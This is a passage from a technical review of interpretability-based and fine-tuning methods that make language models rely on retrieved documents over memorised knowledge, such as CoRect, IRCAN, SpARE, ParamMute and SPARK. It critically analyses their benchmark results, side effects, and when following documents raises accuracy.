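| Llama-2-13B | 49.29 | 74.59 | 76.52 | 40.06 | 50.80 | 53.51 |

On NQ-Swap, the only one of the six datasets built around conflicts, CoRect scores slightly lower than context-aware decoding with Llama-3-8B and 0.8 to 4.7 points higher with the other models. If suppression by late feed-forward layers were the main cause of overrides, I'd expect CoRect, which targets it, to have a larger advantage over context-aware decoding, which ignores the model's internals.

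CoRect's lead in the Llama-3-8B average comes from ordinary questions. It beats context-aware decoding by 4.7 points on HotpotQA, 3.7 on TabMWP and 3.1 on Natural Questions. TabMWP consists of maths problems about tables, where memorised answers are unlikely to be the cause of errors, yet CoRect raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on it from 59.9% to 70.6%. If CoRect makes the model favour words in the prompt generally, that could explain gains on both kinds of question. It might also raise exact-match scores by making the model copy the expected wording.

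CoRect was more accurate in every model than forcing the model to output the target token directly. In one case, forcing the token produced "Ciff Richard" instead of "Cliff Richard", because the target was a wrong fragment of the name. CoRect corrected the mistake because the rest of the model's computation could still affect which token it chose. But adding a modest bonus to the target token's score at the output might do the same. Ma and colleagues didn't compare CoRect with that method, or with applying the same patches to attention writes.

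Li and colleagues got less encouraging results when they compared CoRect with SPARK, their method for learning how much to scale each feed-forward write. On six ordinary question-answering datasets, CoRect raised the average F1 score of Qwen3-1.7B from 56.02 to 60.84 but cut that of Qwen3-8B from 75.08 to 61.01. They write that CoRect also hurt the smaller model, but their own table shows the gain reported here. CoRect may have been tuned less carefully than SPARK, as competing methods often are, and the datasets weren't designed to test conflicts between retrieved text and stored knowledge. Still, a 14-point loss is large enough that anyone considering CoRect should first test it on ordinary questions with their own model.

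### Strengthening neurons that respond to the context

Feed-forward layers can also help a model use its document, and one method tries to strengthen that role. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, looked for individual feed-forward neurons that raise the probability of the context answer. For each neuron, they recorded its activation with and without the context. They then kept the context in the prompt, moved that one activation from its no-context value to its normal value in 20 steps, and added up the effect on the correct answer's probability. Because only one neuron changes, the result is approximately

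$$\text{score}_i \approx P(v_i^{\text{context}}) - P(v_i^{\text{no context}})$$

where $P(v)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $v$.

They picked the 1 to 16 neurons that scored highest on the most examples and multiplied their weights by a factor between 2 and 20. This changes the weights without training, and dividing by the same factor undoes it. The change is the same for every prompt. The method needs examples with known answers only to find the neurons.

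The main test was MemoTrap, which asks a model to complete a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as "early" after "Better late than". The memorized ending therefore conflicts with an instruction rather than with a retrieved document.

| Model | Unmodified | Context-aware decoding | IRCAN | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.52% | 44.56% | 56.08% | 61.83% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.26% | 39.66% | 47.76% | 54.37% |
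| LLaMA-2-13B | 27.08% | 39.23% | 52.24% | 58.64% |

In LLaMA-2-7B, the share of familiar endings fell from 50.96% to 18.55%, so the model was not just making different mistakes. Strengthening the same number of random neurons left accuracy close to normal. This control makes IRCAN's evidence about feed-forward components stronger than AARF's or CoRect's. The chosen neurons were mostly in the top layers, which other researchers suspect of overriding the context, so weakening every feed-forward layer there would weaken these neurons too.

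The method helped chat models less on multiple-choice questions with passages that supported a wrong answer. On one of the two datasets, it raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy only from 39.93% to 42.72%, while context-aware decoding reached 52.86% and a prompt that presented the passage as someone's opinion reached 60.23%.

IRCAN can also sharply reduce a model's performance. With IRCAN switched on, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 50.72% to 36.92%, and LLaMA-2-13B's fell from 23.12% to 12.36%. Other models barely changed. In Li and colleagues' tests on ordinary questions with documents, IRCAN lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 score by about one point and Qwen3-1.7B's by almost eleven. A neuron that helps with a proverb presumably has other uses, and IRCAN amplifies it in those too.

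### Editing the state before the late layers

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpARE, the most precise of these methods. SpARE edits the residual stream at the last token of the prompt rather than editing feed-forward writes. In Llama-3-8B, it makes these edits at layers 13 to 16 of 32, well before the layers that CoRect and AARF mainly target.

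SpARE uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break an internal state into a sum of features. Only a few of the many possible features are active at once, and ideally each has one meaning. Zhao and colleagues divided questions with a knowledge conflict by whether the model had given the context answer or the memory answer, then kept the features whose activity best predicted which answer it gave. The studies of feed-forward activity don't compare these two groups.

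To steer the model towards the document, SpARE removes features associated with memory answers and adds features associated with context answers:

$$h' = h + \alpha\Big(-\sum_i \min(z_i, m_i)\, f_i + \sum_i \max(c_i - z_i, 0)\, f_i\Big)$$

$f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the residual stream, and $z_i$ is the feature's current activity. $m_i$ is its average activity when the model gives memory answers, or zero if the feature isn't associated with those answers, and $c_i$ is the equivalent for context answers. The limits prevent the edit from removing more of a feature than is present or adding more than is missing. When Zhao and colleagues dropped these limits and made the same edit to every prompt, the results were close to those of the unmodified model.

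On NQ-Swap, SpARE raised the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that followed the context from 42.69% to 77.69%. Context-aware decoding reached 65.65%, and adding worked examples whose answers followed contradictory passages reached 73.35%. When Zhao and colleagues steered the model towards memory instead, the share of answers from memory rose from 26.63% to 47.51%. As in earlier work on attention heads and selection signals, getting the model to follow the context was easier than getting it to answer from memory.

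SpARE scored 77.69% and CoRect 79.32% on the same benchmark, but the set-ups were clearly different, since the unmodified models scored 42.69% and 60.67% respectively. A better comparison is with context-aware decoding within each study. SpARE beat it by 12 points with Llama-3-8B, while CoRect scored 0.8 points below it.

Both halves of the edit were necessary. Removing the memory features without adding the context features reduced both context and memory answers to zero, and adding the context features without removing the memory features did worse than no edit. If the model had already formed a context answer that was only outweighed by a stronger memory answer, removing the memory features might have revealed it. But the removal may also have damaged the state so badly that the model could no longer give a usable answer.

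SpARE's success fits the explanation that an earlier signal selects copying or recall. It is also stronger evidence than that of Minder and colleagues, because they found their signal by contrasting explicit instructions, while SpARE's features come from the answers the model gave to conflict questions. Feed-forward layers may still contribute to the override, since the state at layer 13 already contains what earlier ones have written, and the late ones may still write 1979 once recall has been selected. To test this, a researcher could apply SpARE to prompts that normally end in an override and measure whether the late feed-forward writes stop favouring the memory answer.

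## Training a model to rely less on its feed-forward layers

Corrections applied during generation act on a model that was never trained to work with them. Training can let the rest of the network adapt to weaker feed-forward layers, and can also directly teach the model to answer from the document. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did both in *PIP-KAG*. They deleted some of the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which reduced it from 8.03 billion to 6.97 billion parameters, then trained the remaining network to answer from documents. The reduction corresponds to about six of the model's 32 feed-forward layers.

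The first version of the method ran the model with and without the document, then deleted the layers where adding the document most reduced the share of active neurons. This is a strange way to look for the cause of an override, since a layer that becomes less active when the document is present has less opportunity to outweigh it. ParamMute, the revised version, uses a different rule and silences the layers instead of deleting them, so an engineer can switch them back on.

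### How ParamMute works

ParamMute has three steps:

1. For each feed-forward layer, calculate the average activation ratio (the share of neurons with a positive coefficient) on answers labelled unfaithful, and subtract the average on answers labelled faithful.
2. Silence the eight layers with the largest difference.
3. Fine-tune the model on questions with documents while those layers stay silent.

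If $S$ is the set of chosen layers and $u_l$ is the feed-forward write of layer $l$, the suppression is

$$u_l \rightarrow \lambda\,u_l \quad \text{for } l \in S$$

with $\lambda = 0$ by default, so a quarter of the model's feed-forward layers write nothing.

The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Huang and colleagues trained on 32,580 questions, about twice each, with two losses that count equally. If $y$ is the document's answer, $q$ the question and $c$ the document, the losses for one question are

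$$L_1 = -\log P(y \mid q, c)$$

$$L_2 = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\big)$$

$L_1$ is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the right answer more probable when the document is present. $L_2$ compares the answer's probability with and without the document. It is zero only if the document multiplies that probability by at least $e^\gamma$, and $\gamma$ rises from 1 to 5 during training.

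Suppose the model gives 1980 a probability of 50% with the document and 10% without it. The document multiplies the probability by 5, and $\log 5$ is about 1.6, so $L_2$ is zero when $\gamma = 1$ but 3.4 when $\gamma = 5$. By the end of training, the document has to make the answer about 148 times more probable, which is only possible if its probability without the document is below 0.7%. $L_2$ therefore also trains the model to forget correct answers it already knows.

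Neither loss mentions the memory answer. $L_2$ penalises the model for knowing 1980 without the document, but not for believing 1979.

### Where ParamMute's gains come from

On average over the six parts of CoFaithfulQA, ParamMute raised context recall from 63.4% to 69.5% and cut memory recall from 10.9% to 6.2%. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on silencing feed-forward layers, since ordinary fine-tuning with $L_1$ alone gave 67.8% context recall and 6.8% memory recall. KAFT, which fine-tunes on a mixture of true and altered passages, gave 69.2% and 6.9%.

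The table gives the results of removing or replacing parts of the method, again averaged over the six datasets.

| Silenced during training and testing | Fine-tuned | Context recall | Memory recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (unmodified model) | No | 63.37 | 10.89 |
| Nothing | Yes | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Chosen feed-forward layers | Apparently not | 68.57 | 6.32 |
| Chosen feed-forward layers (ParamMute) | Yes | 69.54 | 6.18 |
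| Attention in the same layers | Yes | 68.35 | 6.81 |
| Attention and feed-forward in the same layers | Yes | 62.52 | 6.03 |
| Random feed-forward layers | Yes | 67.65 | 7.20 |
| Middle feed-forward layers | Yes | 67.11 | 6.85 |
| Bottom feed-forward layers | Yes | 62.29 | 7.15 |

Fine-tuning alone produces 99% of the combined method's gain in context recall and 82% of its fall in memory recall. Suppressing the chosen layers as well raises context recall by another 0.07 percentage points and lowers memory recall by another 0.83, or roughly 70 of the 8,155 conflict questions. Some of this difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

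The choice of layers matters. Silencing random layers made the fine-tuned model slightly worse on both measures, so silencing the chosen layers looks better by comparison, by 1.9 points of context recall and 1.0 points of memory recall. But most of the difference in context recall comes from the damage that silencing random layers does. The model can lose the chosen layers without becoming worse at reading documents, but that doesn't show that they are the source of the override.

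Silencing attention in the same layers lowered context recall by 1.1 points and memory recall by only 0.2 points. This slightly favours the feed-forward explanation. However, Huang and colleagues chose the layers by their feed-forward activity, so the attention heads most responsible for overrides could well be in other layers.

The variant without fine-tuning is the hardest result to interpret. A figure caption in *ParamMute* describes it as including only the suppression, which implies that it involves no training. If so, suppressing eight layers in the original model achieves 84% of the gain in context recall and 97% of the fall in memory recall. Suppression and fine-tuning would then be near-substitutes that correct mostly the same overrides. This would be much stronger evidence that feed-forward layers cause the overrides than the comparison between fine-tuned models. But it would also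 mean, surprisingly, that suppressing these eight layers without fine-tuning makes a model use documents better than fine-tuning it with random layers suppressed. The paper lacks a control that suppresses random layers without fine-tuning.

The second loss doesn't seem to reduce overrides. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning raised context recall from 67.8% to 69.5% but left memory recall about the same, at 7.0% compared with 6.8%. We would expect this because the loss doesn't depend on the memory answer.

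Silencing more feed-forward layers keeps lowering memory recall, but context recall falls sharply at ten layers, two more than the default. Silencing whole layers, including attention, gives the lowest memory recall in the table but lowers context recall below that of the unmodified model. Anyone adapting ParamMute to another model should check both kinds of recall as they add layers.

ParamMute has a clearer advantage when the prompt also contains two other retrieved passages. Averaged over the six datasets, its context recall was 71.1%, compared with 68.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 69.1% for KAFT. Its average memory recall was 6.3%, compared with 7.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 7.3% for KAFT. On ConFiQA, though, where the passages contain deliberately false facts, KAFT's average context recall was slightly higher than ParamMute's (71.0% against 69.8%).

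ParamMute does not prevent every override. Huang and colleagues examined 50 of its errors by hand and attributed 11 to stored knowledge, mostly about dates, counts and names. They asked the model each of those 11 questions five more times, and for eight of them it gave the same wrong answer every time. Since the suspected layers were silenced, the memorised answer must be reaching the output by another route, perhaps through attention or the remaining feed-forward layers.

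### SPARK: a gate on each feed-forward layer

ParamMute silences the same layers for every question and every token. SPARK, by Li and colleagues, instead attaches a small gate to every feed-forward layer and lets the gate's value depend on the current token. If $m_l = h_{l-1} + a_l$ is the residual stream as it enters the feed-forward layer, then

$$h_l = m_l + g_l\,u_l, \qquad g_l = 2\,\sigma(w_l \cdot m_l + b_l)$$

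The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the gate $g_l$ lies between 0 and 2. The gate weakens the layer's write when $g_l$ is below 1 and strengthens it when $g_l$ is above 1. Training starts with $w_l$ and $b_l$ at zero, so every gate is initially 1 and the model is unchanged.

In the invented example, 1980 has a logit of 1.4 and 1979 has a logit of 2.4 after the late layer's write. If $w_l \cdot m_l + b_l$ were about −1.39, the gate would be 0.4. The logits would then be 1.76 for 1980 and 1.56 for 1979, so the model would answer 1980.

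SPARK trains only the vector $w_l$ and the number $b_l$ for each layer. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, this is about 147,000 parameters.

SPARK learns the gate values by reinforcement learning because the right values are unknown. For each training question, the model generates four responses. A response earns 1 point if it puts an answer in the required tags, or 0.5 if its format is valid but the answer is missing. It earns another point if the answer matches the target after minor normalisation. The training method, GRPO, then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. One penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's, and another keeps the gate parameters small.

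If three of the four answers are 1979 and one is 1980, all in the right format, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 2, with an average of 1.25. Training then adjusts the gates to make 1980 more likely. If all four answers are 1979, every reward equals the average, so the question gives no signal for adjusting the gates. SPARK therefore can't learn directly from questions where stored knowledge overrides the retrieved text in every answer, although what it learns from other questions might carry over to them.

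In about half of the training questions, the model's stored answer is wrong and the target is the document's correct answer. In the rest, the target is the model's stored answer, which is correct but doesn't appear in the document. The prompt tells the model that the background information may be wrong and that it should judge which source to believe. SPARK therefore trains the model to choose between its sources, and the gates could learn to strengthen feed-forward writes as well as weaken them.

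### What SPARK improves

On six question-answering datasets, SPARK raised the average F1 score of Qwen3-1.7B from 56.0 to 67.0, compared with 65.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B improved much less, from 75.1 to 75.9. Ordinary fine-tuning slightly lowered the larger model's average to 73.7, calculated from its six scores, although the paper's table gives the average as 75.2.

More than half of the smaller model's gain seems to come from formatting. On three of the datasets, the unmodified model averaged 59.9. Rewarding only the format raised the average to 65.2, and the full reward raised it to 69.1. A model that omits the tags around its answer scores badly even if it used the document correctly.

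For Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues also report results according to which source was right. Averaged over the six datasets, the F1 scores are:

| Document | Stored answer | Unmodified | SPARK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Wrong | Right | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Right | Right | 84.8 | 85.5 |

The first row contains the questions on which an override like the right-to-buy error can occur, and SPARK didn't improve the model's performance on them. Nearly all of SPARK's benefit in this model comes from questions with a bad document.

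Many of those bad documents don't contradict the stored answer either. Li and colleagues chose passages that resembled the question but lacked the stored answer. In one example, the question is which club the footballer Joe Ford played for, and the passage is about a different footballer, Peter Ford. The unmodified model answers that it doesn't know, while SPARK gives Manchester United, the correct club. Answering from memory is useful when the documents lack the answer, but a system that must answer only from its documents should not do it.

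The results on ConFiQA are a little more encouraging. SPARK raised Qwen3-8B's exact-match score from 27.2% to 28.6% on questions with one false fact, and from 21.3% to 30.3% on multi-step questions with one false step. These scores are low partly because the prompt invites the model to distrust the background information. Because that information is false in ConFiQA, a model that followed the prompt sensibly would often reject it.

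### What the gates learned

Training moved the gates furthest from 1 in late layers. Li and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity differed between questions where only the stored answer was right and questions where only the document was right. In Qwen3-8B, 58% of the neurons in the last third of the layers showed a significant difference, compared with 0.1% in the first third. Layers with more of these neurons tended to have gates that moved further from 1 (correlation 0.77).

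The correlation uses only the size of each gate's change, so it would be the same whether training had strengthened or weakened the late layers. The neurons may also have little to do with memory. Only one of the two groups of questions comes with a passage that contains the answer, so a neuron that detects whether the passage is relevant would pass the same test. With almost 19,000 questions, even small differences are statistically significant.

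The gate values vary with the kind of question. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart from a question's gate values alone, with an AUC of 0.71. Before training, every gate was 1, so the AUC was 0.5.

Training only the bias $b_l$, so that the gates ignored the input, raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on the three datasets only from 59.9 to 60.2. Li and colleagues conclude that the gates have to adapt to each input, which would count against any method that weakens a fixed set of layers, including ParamMute. But the test may have been unfair, because the bias had little room to change. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 150 training iterations, it would move by only about 0.015 if each iteration made one update, and the gate would stay within 1% of its starting value. Gates that depend on the input can change much more, because thousands of small changes to $w_l$ add up.

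SPARK gates only the feed-forward layers. The paper leaves gating attention heads for future work, so its results can't show that feed-forward layers are a better place for gates than attention heads.

### Training selected experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer is split into many smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

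$$h_l = m_l + \sum_{i \in T} r_i\,\mathrm{FF}_i(m_l)$$

where $T$ is the set of experts that the router picked and $r_i$ is the weight it gave to expert $i$. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. The router already does something similar to SPARK's gates, so an engineer can change which stored knowledge a token meets without changing any of the experts.

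Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts that help a model follow its context. Counting which experts the original routers use most is an unreliable way to find them, because training normally forces routers to spread tokens evenly. Their method, Router Lens, therefore first fine-tunes only the routers on questions with documents. It then counts how often the new routers pick each expert and labels the most frequently picked ones in each layer as context-faithful.

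Changing only the routers raised OLMoE's exact-match accuracy on NQ-Swap from 28.1% to 76.4%, and that of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, from 16.3% to 64.1%. But OLMoE improved even more on SQuAD, from 26.6% to 80.5%, and SQuAD's passages haven't been altered to contradict what models learned in training. Much of the gain probably just comes from learning to give short answers that match the expected wording. The more lenient F1 score rose by similar amounts on the two datasets (37 and 39 points), so the tuned routers don't seem to help with conflicts in particular.

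To test whether the labelled experts mattered, Bai and colleagues switched them off in the tuned models. Exact-match accuracy on NQ-Swap fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM, another mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the same number of originally selected experts reduced accuracy less. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the labelled experts are by definition the ones the tuned routers use most, so removing them would probably damage the model at any task. The share of errors that were memory answers would have been more informative.

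The most useful finding about cause is that the tuned models attended more to the document in middle and late layers, especially to the answer within it, even though training had left the attention layers' weights unchanged. The routers had changed the feed-forward experts' output, which changed where later attention heads attended. Feed-forward layers can therefore contribute to an override before any of them raises the logit of 1979, by making attention less likely to bring in 1980. Across versions of the models with different numbers of tuned layers, the increase in attention to the answer had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in accuracy, though these versions overlap heavily and aren't independent tests.

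Retuning the router of a single early layer substantially improved OLMoE, although most feed-forward interventions target late layers. In MiniCPM, retuning any single layer had almost no effect.

The second stage, CEFT, fine-tunes only the labelled experts. Averaged over four models and five datasets, its exact-match accuracy was 1.3 points higher than with full fine-tuning. In OLMoE, CEFT trained 0.5 billion parameters instead of 6.9 billion. It also did less damage to other abilities than full fine-tuning. After training on NQ-Swap, OLMoE's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 50.5% to 43.6% with CEFT, 32.1% with full fine-tuning and 48.0% with router tuning alone.

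It is less clear that CEFT needs to train the particular experts it selects. An older method that trains the experts favoured by the original router came within 0.8 points of CEFT on average. OLMoE reached 87.5% on NQ-Swap with one expert trained per layer, compared with 90.5% with eight. Every version was trained on NQ-Swap's altered passages before being tested on that dataset, so the model may simply have learned to rely on passages of this kind, and training many different sets of experts might achieve that.

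### Putting the document into the weights

Another approach encodes retrieved documents in the feed-forward layers, where the model also stores knowledge from training. In parametric retrieval-augmented generation, each document becomes a small LoRA adapter, a set of matrices that the system adds to the feed-forward weights when it retrieves that document. To make an adapter, a model rewrites the document and generates three questions and answers about it, and the system trains the adapter on the result. If the search returns several documents, the system adds their adapters together.

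This method strengthens 1980 within the feed-forward layers and leaves the memory of 1979 in place. In the invented example, an adapter that made the late layer add 1.5 more to the logit of 1980 would raise it to 2.9, above the 2.4 for 1979.

Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how much of a document an adapter retains. They wrote 600 questions about news articles published after the models' training data ended, so that the models couldn't know the answers. The percentages of correct answers were:

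| Model | No document | Adapter only | Text only | Text and adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.5 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8 | 20.3 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

The adapters stored very little of the articles. They were nevertheless worth six to seven points when the text was also in the prompt.

The same ordering appeared on 900 ConFiQA questions. The models gave the passage's answer least often with no document, more often with adapters alone, more often still with text alone, and most often with both. So extra support for the document inside the feed-forward layers reduces overrides, at least in these small models. This fits the explanation that the two answers compete in those layers, but, as with CoRect, a large enough push towards 1980 could also reverse an override that attention heads cause.

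The adapters may also help by teaching the models how to answer questions from a passage. To check this, Tang and colleagues trained one general adapter on a mixture of documents and added it to the models that were given the text. On questions that combine several facts, the models usually did better with the document's own adapter. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, scored 73.0% on HotpotQA with the text and the general adapter, and 80.7% with the text and the document's adapter. The exception was Qwen2.5 1.5B on 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar dataset, where it scored 47.3% with the general adapter and 40.0% with the document's. Tang and colleagues don't report this comparison for ConFiQA, so it's unclear how much of the reduction in overrides depends on the document's content.

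The adapters raised the Parametric Knowledge Score, mostly in late layers. Sun and colleagues use this score to detect hallucinations. Using the text and adapter together gave more correct answers than using the text alone, but it also gave a higher score. A detector based on that score could therefore flag more answers as hallucinations even as the model became more faithful to its documents.

Adapters also take up a lot of storage. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, each one is about 6.7 megabytes, so 900 documents need about 6 gigabytes. Tang and colleagues report that current serving software loses more time swapping adapters than it saves by leaving document text out of the prompt. And if someone corrects a date in a document, they have to retrain its adapter, while a correction to text in the prompt takes effect immediately.

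## Judging whether an intervention is worth using

Most of these interventions make a model follow its document more often. That helps with the right-to-buy question, but if the document contained the misprint 1908, the same intervention could replace a correct answer from the model's memory with a wrong one.

### When following the document raises accuracy

Take only the cases where the document and the model's memory disagree, and suppose the model always gives one of the two answers. Let $f$ be the rate at which it follows the document, $p$ the chance that the document is right and $q$ the chance that memory is right. Then

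$$\text{accuracy} = f\,p + (1-f)\,q$$

If an intervention raises $f$ by $d$, accuracy becomes $(f+d)\,p + (1-f-d)\,q$. Subtracting the old accuracy leaves a change of

$$d\,(p - q)$$

The intervention therefore helps only if $p$ is larger than $q$. The two can add up to less than 1 because both sources may be wrong. If $d = 0.15$, accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points when $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.2$, but falls by 4.5 points when $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.6$.

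This assumes that $f$ doesn't depend on which source is right. If it does, let $d_R$ be the change in the rate of following right documents, and $d_W$ the change in the rate of following wrong documents when memory is right. Accuracy then changes by

$$p\,d_R - q\,d_W$$

An intervention that makes a model follow more correct documents and fewer incorrect ones helps regardless of $p$ and $q$. SPARK partly does this in Qwen3-8B, where nearly all its benefit came from questions with a bad document.

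We can tell whether $p$ exceeds $q$ without finding the conflicts. Let $D$ be the share of all questions on which the document is right, and $M$ the share on which memory is right. If each question has one right answer, the two sources agree whenever both are right, so those questions cancel out in $D - M$. Therefore $p$ exceeds $q$ exactly when $D$ exceeds $M$. If the intervention does nothing when the sources agree, it changes accuracy over all questions by $d\,(D - M)$.

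$M$ varies a lot between tasks. On the questions Li and colleagues used to test SPARK on different kinds of conflict, Qwen3-8B's memory was right for 80.8% of the SearchQA questions but only 19.6% of the NewsQA ones. Making the model follow documents more often, regardless of their quality, would improve accuracy only if the documents were right more than about 81% of the time on SearchQA and about 20% on NewsQA.

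Trusting documents makes good sense when rules change over time. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. Ten models answered without documents, and 66% of the 153 wrong answers that were classified gave superseded Australian rules. Web search raised every model's accuracy, to between 84% and 95%, even though the easiest answer to find online is outdated or foreign for some of the questions.

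### Tests with wrong documents

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models, all now well out of date, in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. They gave each model the relevant document, either unchanged or with the answer altered by varying amounts. The table covers cases where either the document or the model's stored knowledge was right, but not both.

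| Model | Followed the document when it was right | Followed the document when memory was right | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 49.0% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 50.0% |

The assumption that $f$ is constant fails here, since every model followed right documents more often than wrong ones. The accuracy column weights the two groups equally, which amounts to setting $p = q = 0.5$. A model that followed right and wrong documents equally often could not score above 50% on this measure, however often it followed them.

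Models were less likely to follow a wrong document when the error was large. In one example, the correct maximum dose was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that dose, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their memory answer. When the probability of that answer was 10 points higher, the rate of following the document was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with documents that were always right. The more consistently Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same answer without a document, the less often it gave the document's answer when given the document. Confidence in memory therefore makes a model less likely to follow a document, whether the document is right or wrong, and the net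 effect depends on how often the model's confident answers are right.

Wu and colleagues turned this into a simple correction. They generated an answer with the document and one without it, and kept whichever had the higher probability relative to other answers of its kind. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It followed wrong documents 21% of the time instead of 61%, but it kept a wrong memory answer 17% of the time instead of 4%. (The paper's own figures are half as large because they count both groups together.)

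That trade would be worse in a system with good documents. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.2$, the correction would gain 0.2 × 39 ≈ 8 points from rejecting wrong documents and lose 0.7 × 13 ≈ 9 points from rejecting right ones. A method that gains 14 points on a balanced test could therefore slightly reduce accuracy in practice.

Newer models are still easy to mislead. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly without a document. A single false statement made them switch to the wrong answer it supported in 75.4% of cases. When the prompt also contained a correct statement, they switched in 21.0% of cases. That rate was 3.9% when the correct statement came first and 38.1% when the false one did.

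A true document can also mislead. For example, the researchers might add the true figure for 2016 to a question about California's minimum wage in 2015. Such statements alone caused 29.3% of answers to switch, but also including the statement that correctly answered the question reduced this to 0.9%. These conflicts are probably common in retrieval systems, because a search for one year's figure can easily return another year's.

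Measuring only an intervention's error rate can hide a loss of correct answers. Telling the models to use only applicable statements, and otherwise to decline to answer, roughly halved the errors from true but inapplicable statements, to 15.1%. But the share of correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models now declined 77.9% of the time. Even when the prompt contained only the correct statement, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

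Small models given misleading passages rarely answer correctly from memory. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, three of them gave 2,350 answers after reading such passages. They repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of these, gave another wrong answer in 36.2% and answered correctly from memory in 4.3%.

*IRB* (2026) reports better results for frontier models. When the search system returned the wrong documents, these models often declined to answer instead of inventing something, and they tended to keep correct answers they already knew. Reasoning models made fewer errors than other models. These findings may not conflict much with the other results, since a document about the wrong subject is easier to reject than a false statement that answers the exact question.

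Frontier models do worse when false information comes as a pattern to copy. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several worked examples of a pseudoscientific rule, with hints such as that it was someone's personal theory. They then asked a question about the real world. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 49.6% of the time and the false rule's answer 40.4% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true answer 12.9% of the time and the false rule's answer 81.9% of the time. Worked examples aren't retrieved documents, so these rates probably don't carry over directly to retrieval.

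The same study also gives a reason for caution about weakening late feed-forward layers. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, some late feed-forward neurons favoured the false rule from the prompt. Resetting 50 of them to the values they had without the examples shifted the gap between the two answers by 0.07 towards the true one, while resetting matched random neurons did almost nothing. The effect was small, but it agrees with the IRCAN results, in which some late feed-forward neurons also supported the prompt's content.

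### Side effects on other abilities

Huang and colleagues measured ParamMute's side effects on tasks without retrieved documents. They used the grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), difficult science questions (GPQA) and conversational questions (CoQA), and varied the strength of the eight layers that had been switched off during training.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | CoQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
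| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.06 | 29.24 | 50.92 |
| ParamMute, layers silenced | 9.93 | 27.90 | 45.55 |
| ParamMute, layers at half strength | 54.36 | 28.79 | 52.32 |
| ParamMute, layers at full strength | 63.70 | 30.58 | 57.50 |

Scores drop when the layers are silenced, which Huang and colleagues interpret as evidence that suppression limits stored knowledge. But the drop is by far the largest in maths, which depends more on calculation than on recalling facts, so the layers evidently do more than store facts about the world. GPQA scores are weak evidence either way, because guessing among four options would score 25%.

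Since the loss is reversible, an engineer could silence the layers only when the prompt contains documents. That wouldn't help with a question such as how much a company's revenue grew, because the model has to take two figures from a document and then calculate. None of these three tests covers questions that require both steps.

Huang and colleagues also measured the perplexity, or improbability, of the correct answers to conflict questions. Without the document, suppression alone raised it, and the full method raised it to an extreme level. With the document, the full method's perplexity was much lower. They take this as evidence that the model now relies on the document. It does show strong reliance, but ParamMute's second training loss directly trains for that. The rise from suppression alone is also ambiguous. The model's answers from memory were wrong on these questions, so making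 the correct answer less probable doesn't show that the wrong one has lost influence. General damage to the model would also raise the perplexity.

SPARK seems much safer. Li and colleagues tested six models on the multiple-choice test MMLU before and after adding the gates. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 60.24 to 59.04, and the other five changed by at most 0.25 points. Fully fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B instead lowered its score by 5.1 points. However, MMLU might not reveal the kind of damage ParamMute caused in maths, where the model has to write out several steps. The gates act on every token, so a test of longer calculations would also be useful.

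### Running costs

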